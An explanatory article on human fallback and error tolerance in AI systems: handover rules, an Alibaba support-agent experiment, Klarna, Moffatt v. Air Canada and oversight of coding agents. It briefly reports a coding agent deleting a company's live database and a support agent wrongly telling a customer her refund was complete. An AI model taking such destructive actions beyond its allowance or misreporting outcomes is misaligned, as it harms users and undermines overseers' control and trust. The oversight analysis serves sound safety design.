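# Human fallback and error tolerance in AI applications

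## How people take over from AI, and what makes an error tolerable

Human fallback means having a person take over, correct or reverse a task that an AI system has failed at or cannot finish. Companies provide it for AI systems that answer customers, write software, read medical scans and drive cars, because all of these systems make mistakes. How much fallback a system needs depends on the error tolerance of its use, meaning how many errors, and of what kind, can occur before the harm outweighs the benefit.

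The harm done by a misplaced decimal point depends on whether someone catches it in time and whether its effects can be reversed. If a shop's chatbot quotes a customer a refund of $2.20 instead of $22, she notices because it is her money. She writes back, and an employee refunds the difference. If a coding assistant sets a discount in the shop's software to 50% instead of 5%, the mistake does almost no harm as long as a colleague or an automated test catches it before release. If it is released, the programmer can restore the earlier version within minutes, but the shop will already have sold some goods at half price. In a hospital, the same slip turns a dose of 0.5 mg into 5 mg. A nurse or pharmacist may catch it. If neither does, the dose can't be taken back, and the first sign of the error may be that the patient falls ill.

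All three places could have the same error rate, but they differ in who can step in, when, and how much that person can still save.

### Forms of human fallback

The earliest a person can step in is before the AI system acts. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build AI agents (software that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as a browser or a database), describes the usual form of approval, in which the agent pauses before each potentially consequential action and waits for explicit confirmation. Some software also lets the person change the action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, which lets a person approve, edit or reject each use of a tool. Approval allows a person to prevent a mistaken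 action, but work stops while they review it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes to reduce this delay by having the software track which planned steps depend on the one awaiting approval, carry on with the rest, and recheck the dependent steps before running them.

In an escalation, an AI system that has been running alone passes responsibility to a person partway through a task. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) distinguishes three triggers: a rule that developers write in advance for certain actions, a request from the agent when it meets uncertainty or an unclear instruction, and a decision by the orchestrator, the program that coordinates several agents, when it detects odd behavior or mounting costs. A human supervisor or the user can also halt the system. A system that escalates only when the agent is in doubt has no protection against errors the agent makes with high confidence,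 because the agent will not ask for help.

Microsoft's design guidance covers what an AI system should do when it is too uncertain to act. It advises designers to work with machine-learning specialists to find the confidence level at which failure becomes more likely or has worse consequences for the user, and to have the system fall back at that point. The fallback can be a person, an older technology or a simpler version of the same model, and the user may not notice the change if the difference is small. If a person takes over, whether a support worker or the user, the system should announce the handover early enough for the user to consent or react. Microsoft lists this pattern under the guideline "Scope services when in doubt" and has a separate guideline on making errors easy to correct.

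The guidance also describes pitfalls, which are at least as useful as its steps. A fallback can come too late to help, or be unable to fix the original problem. Frequent, visible fallbacks disrupt the work. The signal may be unclear, or the user may not know how to take control or what to do afterward. Most of these are failures of the handover, and they can occur even when the system has correctly detected that it can't handle the situation.

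In review, a person inspects the AI system's finished work before relying on it or letting the next stage begin. A draft email is a borderline case because the AI has finished writing but the email hasn't been sent. *Human Oversight and Appropriate Automation*, an Aalto University course page for software developers, distinguishes review, which checks quality, from approval, which preserves authority. A support worker who skims fifty drafts for mistakes is reviewing, while a manager who must sign before a customer loses an account is approving, even if she changes nothing.

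Undo and appeal deal with effects that have already occurred. Casper and colleagues cite a proposal from Google Cloud for "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that an operator can reverse each group as a unit. They also cite a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy, according to which stopping an agent is not enough if nobody can reverse what it has already done. In an appeal, the affected person asks a human to reconsider, in some cases by legal right. Appeal is the only one of these forms that still works when nobody inside the organization has noticed anything wrong, but the affected person must notice the problem and make the effort to appeal.

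Real systems mix the forms. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) sets out four levels of human involvement in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). At the strictest level, a person approves every action. At the second, the person approves significant steps, such as a payment, and can take over at any time. At the third, the agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount. At the loosest, the agent works without approval and someone may audit its actions later. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) similarly divides oversight of agents into auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time and steering.

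### What makes an error tolerable

Whether an error is tolerable depends first on how severe its consequences could be. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* rates an agent as high-stakes if it can reach sensitive personal or financial data, create legal liability, alter critical code or affect someone's health. It ranks scheduling, summarizing and writing résumés low. This is a sensible first sort, though the ranking of résumés is debatable because a false line in one can lead to someone losing a job.

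Reversibility is separate from severity. It concerns whether anyone can undo an effect, and how much time, money and effort that takes. An outage that stops a whole company may end with one command, while a clumsy email to a client is minor but permanent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) contrasts deleting a database with flagging an entry in it, and sending an external email with drafting one. The text of the email can be identical in both cases, so a designer who has the AI stop at the draft makes its errors easier to undo without improving the AI. Many actions fall between reversible and irreversible. Partnership on AI notes that when an agent acts through another company's service, reversal depends on that company's conditions.

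An error can be undone only after someone notices it, so it also matters who notices and how soon. The customer who was owed $22 complained about getting $2.20. If the chatbot had offered her $220, she might well have kept quiet, and the shop would have learned of the mistake from its accounts. In *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, an essay for Columbia University's engineering school, Kaffes warns that the mistakes to worry about happen quietly, quickly and at scale, and that people may need hours or days to notice them. Tomašev and colleagues use the term verifiability for the ease and cost of checking a result. When results are easy and inexpensive to check, as with code that must pass automated tests, an operator can tolerate a high raw error rate because few errors get past the check. Open-ended research has no such test, and checking it may take nearly as much labor as doing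 it.

Partnership on AI lists an agent's "affordances", such as memory that persists between sessions and the freedom to choose and chain tools, as a third factor beside stakes and reversibility. An agent with more affordances can carry a small early mistake through many later steps before the result looks wrong.

Whether a person can take over also depends on the time between the warning and the harm. A customer can wait ten minutes for a support worker, but a driver who must take the wheel back at highway speed may have seconds, and will spend some of them working out what is happening. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises the same difficulty for software agents, which can operate at superhuman speed and scale, and adds that emergency stop switches and rollbacks may fail when an agent's actions are consequential and irreversible. If a person cannot understand the situation before the harm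 arrives, the machine has to reach a safe state by itself first, for example by stopping, and the person can take over afterwards.

Organizations are likely to set up human fallback more carefully when they bear the losses from errors. A shop that pays for its chatbot's overgenerous refunds has good reason to watch them. If an error loses the customer money instead and the customer never complains, the shop's books won't show it, and the system will look more reliable than it is. *AI Agents Under EU Law* discusses a warning by the legal scholar Fink that the human overseer may become a "liability sponge", held responsible for failures that no overseer could realistically have prevented. An organization could then blame the overseer and spend less on its other safeguards.

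The last property is whether failures are correlated. In a correlated failure, many copies of a system fail or request human help at once, from one cause. A bad update to a chatbot can cause the same error in ten thousand conversations within an hour, whereas ten support workers who misread a refund policy will do so in different ways and on different days. A business that can handle two hundred scattered errors a day may be unable to handle two hundred in ten minutes, because the people who would fix them are all busy with the first few.

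### A simple handover rule

Some of these properties fit into a short calculation. Let *p* be the AI's chance of error on a particular case, and *q* the person's chance of error on the same case. Let *C* be the cost of an uncaught error and *h* the cost of a handover, including the person's time and the delay. If the AI keeps the case, the expected cost is *pC*. If a person takes it, the operator pays *h* for certain and still faces an expected cost of *qC* from the person's own mistakes. Handing over is therefore cheaper when

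*h* + *qC* < *pC*, which rearranges to *p* − *q* > *h*/*C*.

The person's chance of error, *q*, must be lower than the AI's by more than *h*/*C*, the ratio of the two costs. The handover threshold, the estimated chance of AI error above which a case goes to a person, is therefore *q* + *h*/*C*, or *h*/*C* if the person never errs.

That last version is more than half a century old. C. K. Chow, an engineer at IBM, studied machines that read printed characters and could either name a character or reject it for "rescan or manual inspection". His January 1970 paper, reprinted in Agrawala (1977), *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, gives the best policy: reject whenever the probability of the machine's top guess falls below 1 − *t*. The threshold *t* is the extra cost of a rejection divided by the extra cost of an error, both relative to a correct reading. If a correct reading costs nothing, *t*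 is *h*/*C*. Chow credited the rule to his 1957 paper and used the 1970 one to work out how errors and rejections trade off.

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) explains that Chow's rule, which has no *q*, is the special case in which whoever receives the rejected item always gets it right. Researchers who build systems that learn when to hand over have since added the person's errors to the rule. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a version that passes a case to the human whenever the human's chance of being right exceeds the model's. This is the rule above with no penalty for handing over (*h* = 0).

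The dollar figures in this table are invented, to show how the rule behaves.

| Case | Cost of a handover (*h*) | Cost of an uncaught error (*C*) | *h*/*C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support answer | $5 | $20 | 0.25 |
| Code change that a programmer can revert | $50 | $200 | 0.25 |
| Deleting live data | $50 | $500,000 | 0.0001 |
| Clinical decision | $30 | $100,000 | 0.0003 |

Suppose the chatbot gets 10% of a certain kind of query wrong and support staff get 3% wrong. The gap of 0.07 is well short of the 0.25 needed to justify a handover, so the chatbot should keep the query. Its errors cost $2 per case on average, while the handover and the staff's own errors would cost $5.60. In the clinical row, if the AI errs on 1% of cases and the doctor on 0.8%, the gap is only 0.002, but this exceeds the threshold of 0.0003, and handing over cuts the expected cost from $1,000 to $830. If the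 doctor also errs on 1%, the handover adds $30 without reducing the expected number of errors. Under this rule, even high stakes justify a handover only when the person is less likely than the AI to get the case wrong.

The actions at both ends of the table involve software. The same agent and programmer could be involved in both, and the programmer's attention costs $50 in each case, but the thresholds differ by a factor of 2,500 because only one of the actions can be reverted. A single threshold for "coding agents" therefore makes little sense, since the threshold depends on the action. An operator can also change it. If a tested backup reduced the cost of a wrong deletion to $2,000, *h*/*C* would rise from 0.0001 to 0.025.

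Chow's formulas also show how much work a low threshold leaves to people. In one of his examples, a machine sorts items into two equally common classes by a single measurement, which follows a bell curve in each class. If the two peaks are four standard deviations apart, a machine that must answer every time errs on 2.3% of items. With a threshold of 0.25, it hands over about 3% of items to people, and its errors fall to 1.1%. With a threshold of 0.0001, it hands over 62%, and errors fall to roughly eight in a million. Returns diminish steeply as the threshold falls, because the threshold equals the rate at which further handovers remove errors. Avoiding one more error takes about four handovers at 0.25 and about ten thousand at 0.0001.

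A hospital may be unable to put a dollar figure on a misdiagnosis. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) acknowledges that the cost of a rejection can also be hard to state, for instance when it comes in different units from the cost of an error. The paper analyzes two alternatives. An operator can cap the error rate on the cases the machine keeps and let it keep as many as possible, or fix the share of cases it keeps and minimize the errors among them. The paper proves that both lead to the same kind of policy as Chow's, with a cutoff on the expected loss of each case. So even if a hospital doesn't put a price on errors, the cutoff it uses implies one.

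Engineers often use a blunter rule than the cost-based one. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent escalates if its chance of success falls below a set level, the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. The cost-based rule would let a reliable agent send a routine email, which is irreversible but nearly harmless, whereas the blunt rule stops it every time if sending email is on the list. But the list protects against a confident mistake even when the estimate of *p* is badly off.

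### Three assumptions behind the rule

The rule assumes that the operator knows *p*. Chow pointed out that an engineer could calculate a machine's error rate from its rejections, without anyone identifying the errors. This works only if the machine's probabilities are accurate, and Tomašev and colleagues note that current AI models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. Low thresholds are also harder to verify. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below one in 10,000, an operator needs about 30,000 representative cases without a single error. For the comparison with *q*, Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the program assigning cases must have probabilities fine-grained enough to locate where the human is better and where the model is. That becomes unattainable when the human relies on information the program cannot observe, such as what a doctor has learned from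 treating the same patient for years.

The rule also assumes that a person is available, and that *h* and *q* stay constant however many cases arrive. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a monitoring program that escalates five actions a day to its reviewer with one that escalates five hundred. The second produces more oversight but a worse outcome, because each request uses up attention and makes the reviewer more likely to approve without looking. In the paper's demonstration, safety peaks at an escalation rate below 100%. Casper and colleagues report that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity have both identified this approval fatigue as a core weakness of agents that ask permission for each action. Because *q* rises with the number of handovers, a threshold that looks right for a single case can be wrong when a thousand arrive.

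Finally, the rule assumes that the person errs independently of the machine. Averaging *q* over all cases can mislead, because the cases that reach a person are the ones the AI found hard, and people may find them hard for the same reasons, such as a blurred scan. The person may also have seen the AI's answer first. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, then makes the person more likely to repeat the AI's errors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI errs on one case in 100 and a reviewer working alone would catch nine in ten of those errors. One case in 1,000 then slips past both. If the reviewer catches only half of the errors after reading the AI's answer, one in 200 gets through, five times as many.

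## Customer support: Alibaba's experiment with supervised AI agents

Customer support seems well suited to human fallback because most errors leave time for a person to correct them. In August 2024 the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba tested this with an AI agent that talked to customers while human workers stood by to take over. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the results. Workers who took over because a question was too hard for the AI did about as well as workers who had handled such chats from the start. Those who took over when the customer was already annoyed did much worse.

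### How a chat reaches a person

Alibaba ran the experiment on Taobao, its main online marketplace, which had about 38,000 support workers in 2024. They are gig workers who answer customers by text, about three at a time on average, and earn a fee per chat. Before the experiment, a simple rule-based chatbot sorted the inquiries and passed the ones it couldn't resolve to a worker, who followed a decision tree of standard replies and actions.

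In May 2024 Alibaba introduced an agent built on a large language model. With the agent in place, a chat went through these steps:

1. The system sorted each incoming chat. "AI-eligible" chats concerned standardized problems that the agent could in principle resolve alone. They made up less than 10% of the total, and workers handled the rest from start to finish.
2. In an AI-eligible chat, the agent looked at the customer's orders and earlier chats to identify the problem, asked questions to pin it down, and applied the same standard procedures that workers use.
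3. A worker was responsible for the chat throughout. She could follow it on a dedicated screen while serving other customers.
4. Two monitoring programs also followed the chat, since no worker could read everything. One looked for frustration in the customer's wording. The other looked for requests that had drifted outside the agent's range.
5. If either program detected a high risk of failure, it transferred the chat to the worker, who then had to finish it. The worker could also step in before any alarm.

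Wang and colleagues call a takeover a technical escalation if the customer's request was beyond the agent's abilities, and an emotional escalation if the program detected frustration or doubt about the service. If the worker stepped in first, the escalation is human-initiated.

In one reported example, a customer paid 653 for a product and was refunded only 598. The AI agent apologized, looked at a screenshot of the refund and replied that it had gone through and there was no issue. After three rounds of messages, a worker took over, asked for the order number and found that the refund had left out a service fee. She refunded the rest, and the customer thanked her. Human fallback worked well here because the customer knew exactly how much was missing, the company held the money, and the worker had the authority to pay it.

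### What the agent changed

Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of 647 workers to work with the agent, while the other 345 kept handling every chat themselves. The trial ran from August 15 to 31. Wang and colleagues measured how each group's daily results changed from the first half of August to the second, then subtracted the change among the control workers from the change among those with the agent. The data cover 680,676 chats, including those from the two baseline weeks.

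The researchers measured how long each chat lasted, how the customer rated it on a scale of one to five, and whether the customer came back about the same issue within seven days. Across the whole dataset, chats lasted just under eight minutes on average, the average rating was 3.57, and customers came back after 43% of chats. Because people handled nearly all of these chats, the 43% return rate shows that the human support against which the AI is judged was itself far from reliable.

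AI-eligible chats became about 15% shorter with the agent. (The paper's figure is 16.8%, a difference between logarithms that equals 15.5% as an ordinary percentage.) Customers rated them 0.412 points lower. Repeat contacts rose by 2.3 percentage points, which is not statistically significant, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent had little effect on whether problems got solved. But the agent may well have left a few more problems unsolved, because the margin of error extends to a rise of about five points, and when the researchers repeated the analysis by the hour instead of by the day, they found a significant rise of 2.5 points.

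The chats that the agent took no part in improved slightly. They became 1.8% shorter, and customers rated them 0.091 points higher. Workers with the agent switched away from these chats less often and spent about six seconds less per chat on other things. The agent had reduced their workload, and they gave part of the attention this freed to customers who needed a person.

Across all chats, service became about 3% faster, with no significant change in ratings or repeat contacts. Only 5.8% of the chats in the data were AI-eligible, so a small gain on the other 94% was enough to offset a large loss on these. If both effects stayed the same size, the average rating would start to fall once the agent handled about 18% of chats. The effects would probably change, though, since workers with more spare attention could do more for the remaining customers. Still, a company that tried such an agent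 on 5% of its chats and saw no harm in the average would learn little about the effect of using it on half of them.

### Which takeovers worked

To see when human help made a difference, Wang and colleagues matched 11,069 of the supervised chats with similar chats that control workers had handled alone. The twelve matching characteristics included the type of problem, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, and the worker's past performance. The table shows how the supervised chats differed from their matches, with the durations converted from logarithms to percentages.

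| How the chat went | Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 4,879 (44.1%) | 21% longer | No significant change | No significant change |
| Emotional escalation | 954 (8.6%) | 50% longer | 6.0 points higher | 0.928 lower |
| Human-initiated escalation | 1,362 (12.3%) | 10% longer | 3.2 points lower (weak evidence) | 0.524 lower |
| No escalation | 3,874 (35.0%) | 48% shorter | No significant change | 0.858 lower |

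The agent finished only about a third of its chats alone, although Alibaba had given it the easy ones. Most of the others were technical escalations, and the fallback worked for these. Customers waited longer, but they were as satisfied as customers who had talked to a person throughout, and no more likely to contact support again. After emotional escalations, wait times, satisfaction and repeat contacts were all worse.

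The last row is the most surprising. These chats took half the usual time and solved as many problems as workers did, yet customers marked them down almost as severely as the chats that ended in frustration. They were also four times as common, so they account for roughly two-thirds of the overall drop in ratings, while emotional escalations account for less than a fifth. Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked the agent's way of communicating. Whatever the cause, human fallback didn't address it, because an alarm for frustration doesn't detect customers who are mildly dissatisfied and say nothing, and no worker had seen a reason to step in.

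These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main results because Alibaba randomized the workers but not the escalations, and the matching used only information available at the start of each chat. An emotional escalation is by definition a chat in which the customer later became annoyed or suspicious. The customer in the matched chat began in the same tone but may well have stayed calm. Annoyed customers tend to give low ratings to people too, so some of the 0.928-point gap would appear even if the AI had annoyed nobody.

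The same bias makes the technical result more convincing, because those chats probably turned out harder than their matches and the workers still achieved equal ratings. The chats without escalation had gone smoothly enough not to trigger an alarm, which should have helped their ratings, so selection is unlikely to explain their low ratings.

The ratings are also sparse. Customers rated 17% of chats, and the share was similar for workers with and without the agent. It ranged across the table's rows from about 15% for human-initiated escalations to 23% for emotional ones. The result for emotional escalations is based on 446 ratings, counting both the supervised chats and their matches.

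### Why annoyed customers were harder to help

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure partly to timing. Frustration alarms tended to go off late in a chat, after the customer's messages had already turned negative. Technical alarms came much earlier, as did workers' own decisions to step in. A worker who takes over late faces the same unsolved problem as one who takes over early, but by then the customer has repeated herself several times and expects to have to do it again.

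Human-initiated escalations give some support to this explanation. Customers came back less often after them than in the matched chats, but more often after emotional escalations, and the difference is too large to put down to chance. Ratings were 0.524 points lower after human-initiated escalations and 0.928 points lower after emotional ones, but that difference could be chance in samples this small. Another possible explanation is that workers stepped into the chats they thought they could save.

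The second explanation is that workers made less effort after emotional escalations. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after technical ones. Wang and colleagues had a language model grade the transcripts, and it classed the workers as proactive in 44% of emotional cases and 58% of technical ones. It also gave them lower marks in emotional cases for seeking information and offering solutions, though not for empathy. Two research assistants graded 500 chats without seeing the model's marks, and their grades matched the model's more than 90% of the time on these measures.

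The researchers connect this with learned helplessness, in which people give up after learning that their actions make no difference. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, similarly says in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers try less because they know how hard it is to turn a bad experience around.

Workers' reduced effort is probably the smaller part of the explanation. One message fewer out of ten seems too little to lose a customer's goodwill, and a worker may write less because the customer has stopped answering. It isn't possible to tell from the transcripts whether the worker or the customer gave up, but either explanation is a reason to hand over sooner. The simple handover rule treats the person's chance of error, *q*, as fixed, but on Taobao it seems to have risen while the AI kept trying. A system that hands over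 only when failure looks certain therefore gives the person a case that they are also likely to fail.

Pay may also have mattered. For ordinary chats, workers earned a fee multiplied by a bonus for quality. For AI-eligible chats, Wang and colleagues describe only a fee based on the number of chats, whether or not the agent had handled them. Workers may therefore have had little to gain from rescuing a difficult chat. Pay can't explain why they tried harder after technical escalations than after emotional ones, since the same scheme applied to both.

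Alibaba could instead have specialists supervise the AI. They would watch its chats more closely and might catch frustration sooner. But Wang and colleagues say specialists would gradually lose touch with ordinary customer problems and spend their days with people the AI had already let down. "Who wants that?" Lu asks, and she suggests extra training, incentives and recognition for anyone who does the job. Specialization would also give up the improvement in the other chats, which came from having the same workers do both jobs. The cheaper fix is to make the frustration alarm more sensitive, though that would send more chats to people.

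### Evidence from other designs

Alibaba's agent was an early one, and language models have improved a great deal since 2024. A current model could handle more standardized questions, so the 44% share of technical escalations is a poor guide to what a company would see today. A current model might also annoy fewer customers. The difficulty of helping an annoyed customer is less likely to have changed, because it depends on the customer and the worker.

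In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a different arrangement at Alibaba, using an assistant the company had developed in 2023. The AI suggested a diagnosis and a solution only to the worker, who could send the text, change it or ignore it. Ratings rose on average, but the share of customers who came back within three days didn't change significantly. The two experiments covered different kinds of chats, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they fit the idea that customers respond to how a person or a machine treats them as well as to whether their problem gets solved.

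The weakest workers in that experiment gained the most, while the top fifth received lower ratings and more repeat contacts, a decline that does not show up in the averages. When these top workers used the assistant, they spent more time away from the customer they were serving and took longer to answer. An AI assistant can therefore lower good workers' performance even when a person approves every message.

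In *When AI Decides*, Fang, Yuan and Zhang tested an AI with more authority in an experiment involving nearly one million customers of a large e-commerce platform. The AI examined customers' evidence and offered some of them a partial refund without requiring a return. The platform paid out more in refunds but saved on processing, and customers who got the offers bought more afterward, so it gained overall. Some customers also showed signs of strategic behavior, which presumably means they learned how to get refunds they didn't deserve.

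An overpaid customer, like the shop's customer who was offered $220 when she was owed $22, has no reason to ask for a human agent. The platform could tolerate these errors because it saved more than it lost, but it could only know this by tracking the totals, because no individual chat would have looked like a failure.

### Klarna and the demand for a human

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, is probably the best-known example of a company that replaced human support with AI and then changed course. In February 2024, it announced that a chatbot built with OpenAI was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time workers (Fortune, 2024). It also reported that the average conversation took two minutes instead of 11 and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%.

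In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and ended up with "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a human. According to Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, the new effort began as a pilot with two freelance workers, who could choose their own hours, and a spokesperson said that Klarna was "still AI-first". Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*, describes Klarna as part of an "AI boomerang", in which employers hire people again for work they had given to AI.

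Klarna added a human option while its AI system kept growing, although this is often described as a retreat from AI. Tuck School of Business, for instance, says Klarna scaled its AI system down. But on an earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, covered by the trade publication Customer Experience Dive, Siemiatkowski said the AI was doing the work of 853 workers, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million. Klarna's quarterly spending on customer service and operations rose from $42 million to $50 million, but its active users grew by 32% over the same year, so spending per user fell by about a tenth.

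Whether quality suffered is harder to establish. Klarna claimed that customers were as satisfied with the AI as with people. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said that customers had complained of generic answers and of an AI that couldn't deal with complicated questions. Both can be true, because if most customers ask something simple, such as whether their payment went through, the average will look fine, as Alibaba's overall averages did, even if the AI does badly on the rest.

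In a podcast interview summarized by Customer Experience Dive, Siemiatkowski has since described AI as the cheap service that everyone gets and human contact as a "VIP experience". He also said that Klarna should offer a human connection to everyone who wants one. These aims are compatible only if Klarna has enough staff for every customer who asks, and many may ask. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 business and private customers in February and March 2026. Half said that a company's use of generative AI made their interactions easier, but 87% said it was essential that the company also offer a way to reach a person.

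The survey can't show how many of that 87% would use the option, but it suggests that people are more willing to try the AI when they can see a way to reach a human. When Gartner asked customers who were unwilling to deal with AI what might change their minds, the most common answer was the ability to switch to a human. Eric Keller, an analyst at Gartner, warns against making AI a compulsory first step, because customers who go through several failed attempts before reaching a person are less likely to use the tool again. He recommends that the AI try to resolve an issue only when its confidence is high, which amounts to a handover threshold. Taobao's late alarms for frustration show what can happen without an early threshold.

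Reaching a person may not be enough if the customer doesn't realize it. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a year-long experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 support workers and more than 250,000 conversations. Workers with AI-suggested replies answered 22% faster, and customers generally liked this. But when a chatbot had failed customers and a worker then replied very quickly, they suspected they were still talking to a bot, and their frustration carried over to the worker. In these cases, slower replies improved customers' mood.

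A company could respond to this by making the handover obvious, as Microsoft's guidance recommends. For instance, the worker could give her name and mention a detail of the problem that the bot had missed. This would be better than slowing workers down to make them seem human, which would waste customers' time. Zhang and Narayandas also found that when customers complained repeatedly about the same thing, such as late deliveries, faster and more empathetic replies barely improved their mood, because the replies didn't fix the underlying problem.

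### When a person can't or won't fix the error

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the customer reached a person easily, but the chatbot's error still went uncorrected. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, customers who had already traveled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets at full price and applied for the refund within a week.

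People at Air Canada had at least two chances to prevent or repair the damage. Moffatt phoned on the day of the first booking to ask about the discount, and a representative quoted a fare of about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that either of them brought up applying for it later. In February 2023, after weeks of emails, Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A representative admitted that it contained "misleading words", promised that the company would update the chatbot, and pointed to the link. The airline still refused the refund, though it said it had provided a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

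Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since a chatbot is just part of the company's website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer has no reason to check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

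The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked, so the false answer may have come from a script instead of a language model. Neither point matters much for human fallback. By February 2023 an Air Canada employee had seen the evidence and agreed that the answer was misleading. Either she lacked the authority to pay or the company didn't want her to. Correcting the error then depended on the customer's willingness to pursue about C$650 for more than a year. Most people who received the same answer would presumably have given up, and Air Canada would have kept their money.

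### Cheap and expensive errors

On this evidence, errors in customer support do the least harm when the AI doesn't know what to do and the system recognizes this early. On Taobao, passing such a question to a worker added about a minute and a half to a chat of average length, with no measurable loss of satisfaction. A company with enough workers can tolerate many of these errors and should escalate freely. A refund that is too small is also easy to correct if the customer notices and the worker can pay the difference on the spot.

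The harm grows quickly once the customer has to fight for the correction. She may be missing the same amount of money, but she has also lost patience with the company, and a worker who joins at that point often can't restore it. Customers rarely complain about errors in their favor, so the company has to look for them itself, for example by checking a random sample of the refunds its AI has approved.

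A false statement about prices, deadlines or rights can do the most harm, because the customer may act on it before anyone at the company sees it. A worker could have refunded part of Moffatt's fare but couldn't have undone the decision to fly. A chatbot that gives one customer a wrong rule will also probably give it to many others. For such answers, a company shouldn't rely on a worker who waits for complaints. It can have the chatbot quote the written policy directly, or have a person approve each rule before the chatbot uses it.

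## Software: how programmers supervise coding agents

Before they used AI, software companies already had good ways to catch and undo mistakes, because human programmers make many. New code doesn't affect customers until someone releases it, and programmers keep every earlier version. A coding agent, which reads a project's files, writes code and runs commands, can therefore get a lot wrong without doing much harm. But the harm stays small only if a person or an automated test checks the code, and agents now write code faster than people can read it.

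### Where a programmer can step in

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to add a 5% discount to a shop's checkout. At a careful company, the change goes through these stages:

1. The agent proposes a plan. The programmer can correct a misunderstanding before any code exists.
2. The agent edits files and runs commands, usually in a separate copy of the project. The programmer can approve or refuse each action, or watch and interrupt.
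3. Automated tests run the code and compare the results with the right answers, for instance that a $100 order now costs $95. The agent can often fix a failure itself, and the programmer takes over if it can't.
4. The agent or the programmer submits the change as a pull request, a proposal to add it to the shared code. Version control, which records every edit, shows a colleague exactly which lines differ. The colleague can comment, approve or refuse.
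5. The company releases the change in steps, perhaps to 1% of customers first. If their orders start to fail, an engineer stops the release.
6. If a fault appears later, a programmer reverts the change, which restores the earlier version.

An error does more harm the later someone catches it. At the second stage it wastes a few minutes, while at the sixth it has already cost the shop or its customers money. Some errors bypass the later stages because a command takes effect as soon as the agent runs it. If the agent can reach live data, it can do damage before anyone reviews the command. An agent deleted the company PocketOS's live database this way.

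Most of what agents do is less dangerous. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents built on Claude, the company's AI model. About half of the actions were in software engineering, and only 0.8% of the whole sample appeared irreversible. That estimate comes from Claude, which had access to each action but not to the whole system around it. Even a rate this low can still matter, because an agent sometimes takes more than a hundred actions on a single instruction.

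Anthropic considers software "unusually amenable to supervisory oversight" because of its tests and reviews. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's output may take far more effort. Programmers' habits are therefore a doubtful model for other fields.

### From approving each step to watching

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally relied on approval at the second stage. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default settings required permission for every change to a file and every shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system), so a programmer couldn't start a large task and walk away. Users could turn off some or all of these requests, and many did as they gained experience.

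Anthropic found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of sessions with full automatic approval. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users with around 10 sessions. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

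Experienced users trust the agent more and also interrupt it more, because they let it run and step in when something looks wrong. New users who approve every action can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt. Anthropic concludes that good oversight doesn't require approving every action, as long as the person can intervene when it matters.

This is plausible, but the figures don't show that experienced users catch as many errors as they would by approving each step. Some of their interruptions replace refusals, which the study didn't count as interruptions. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more correction however they were supervised. And the most common reasons for interrupting, which Claude identified from 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns, show that many interruptions have little to do with errors.

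| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
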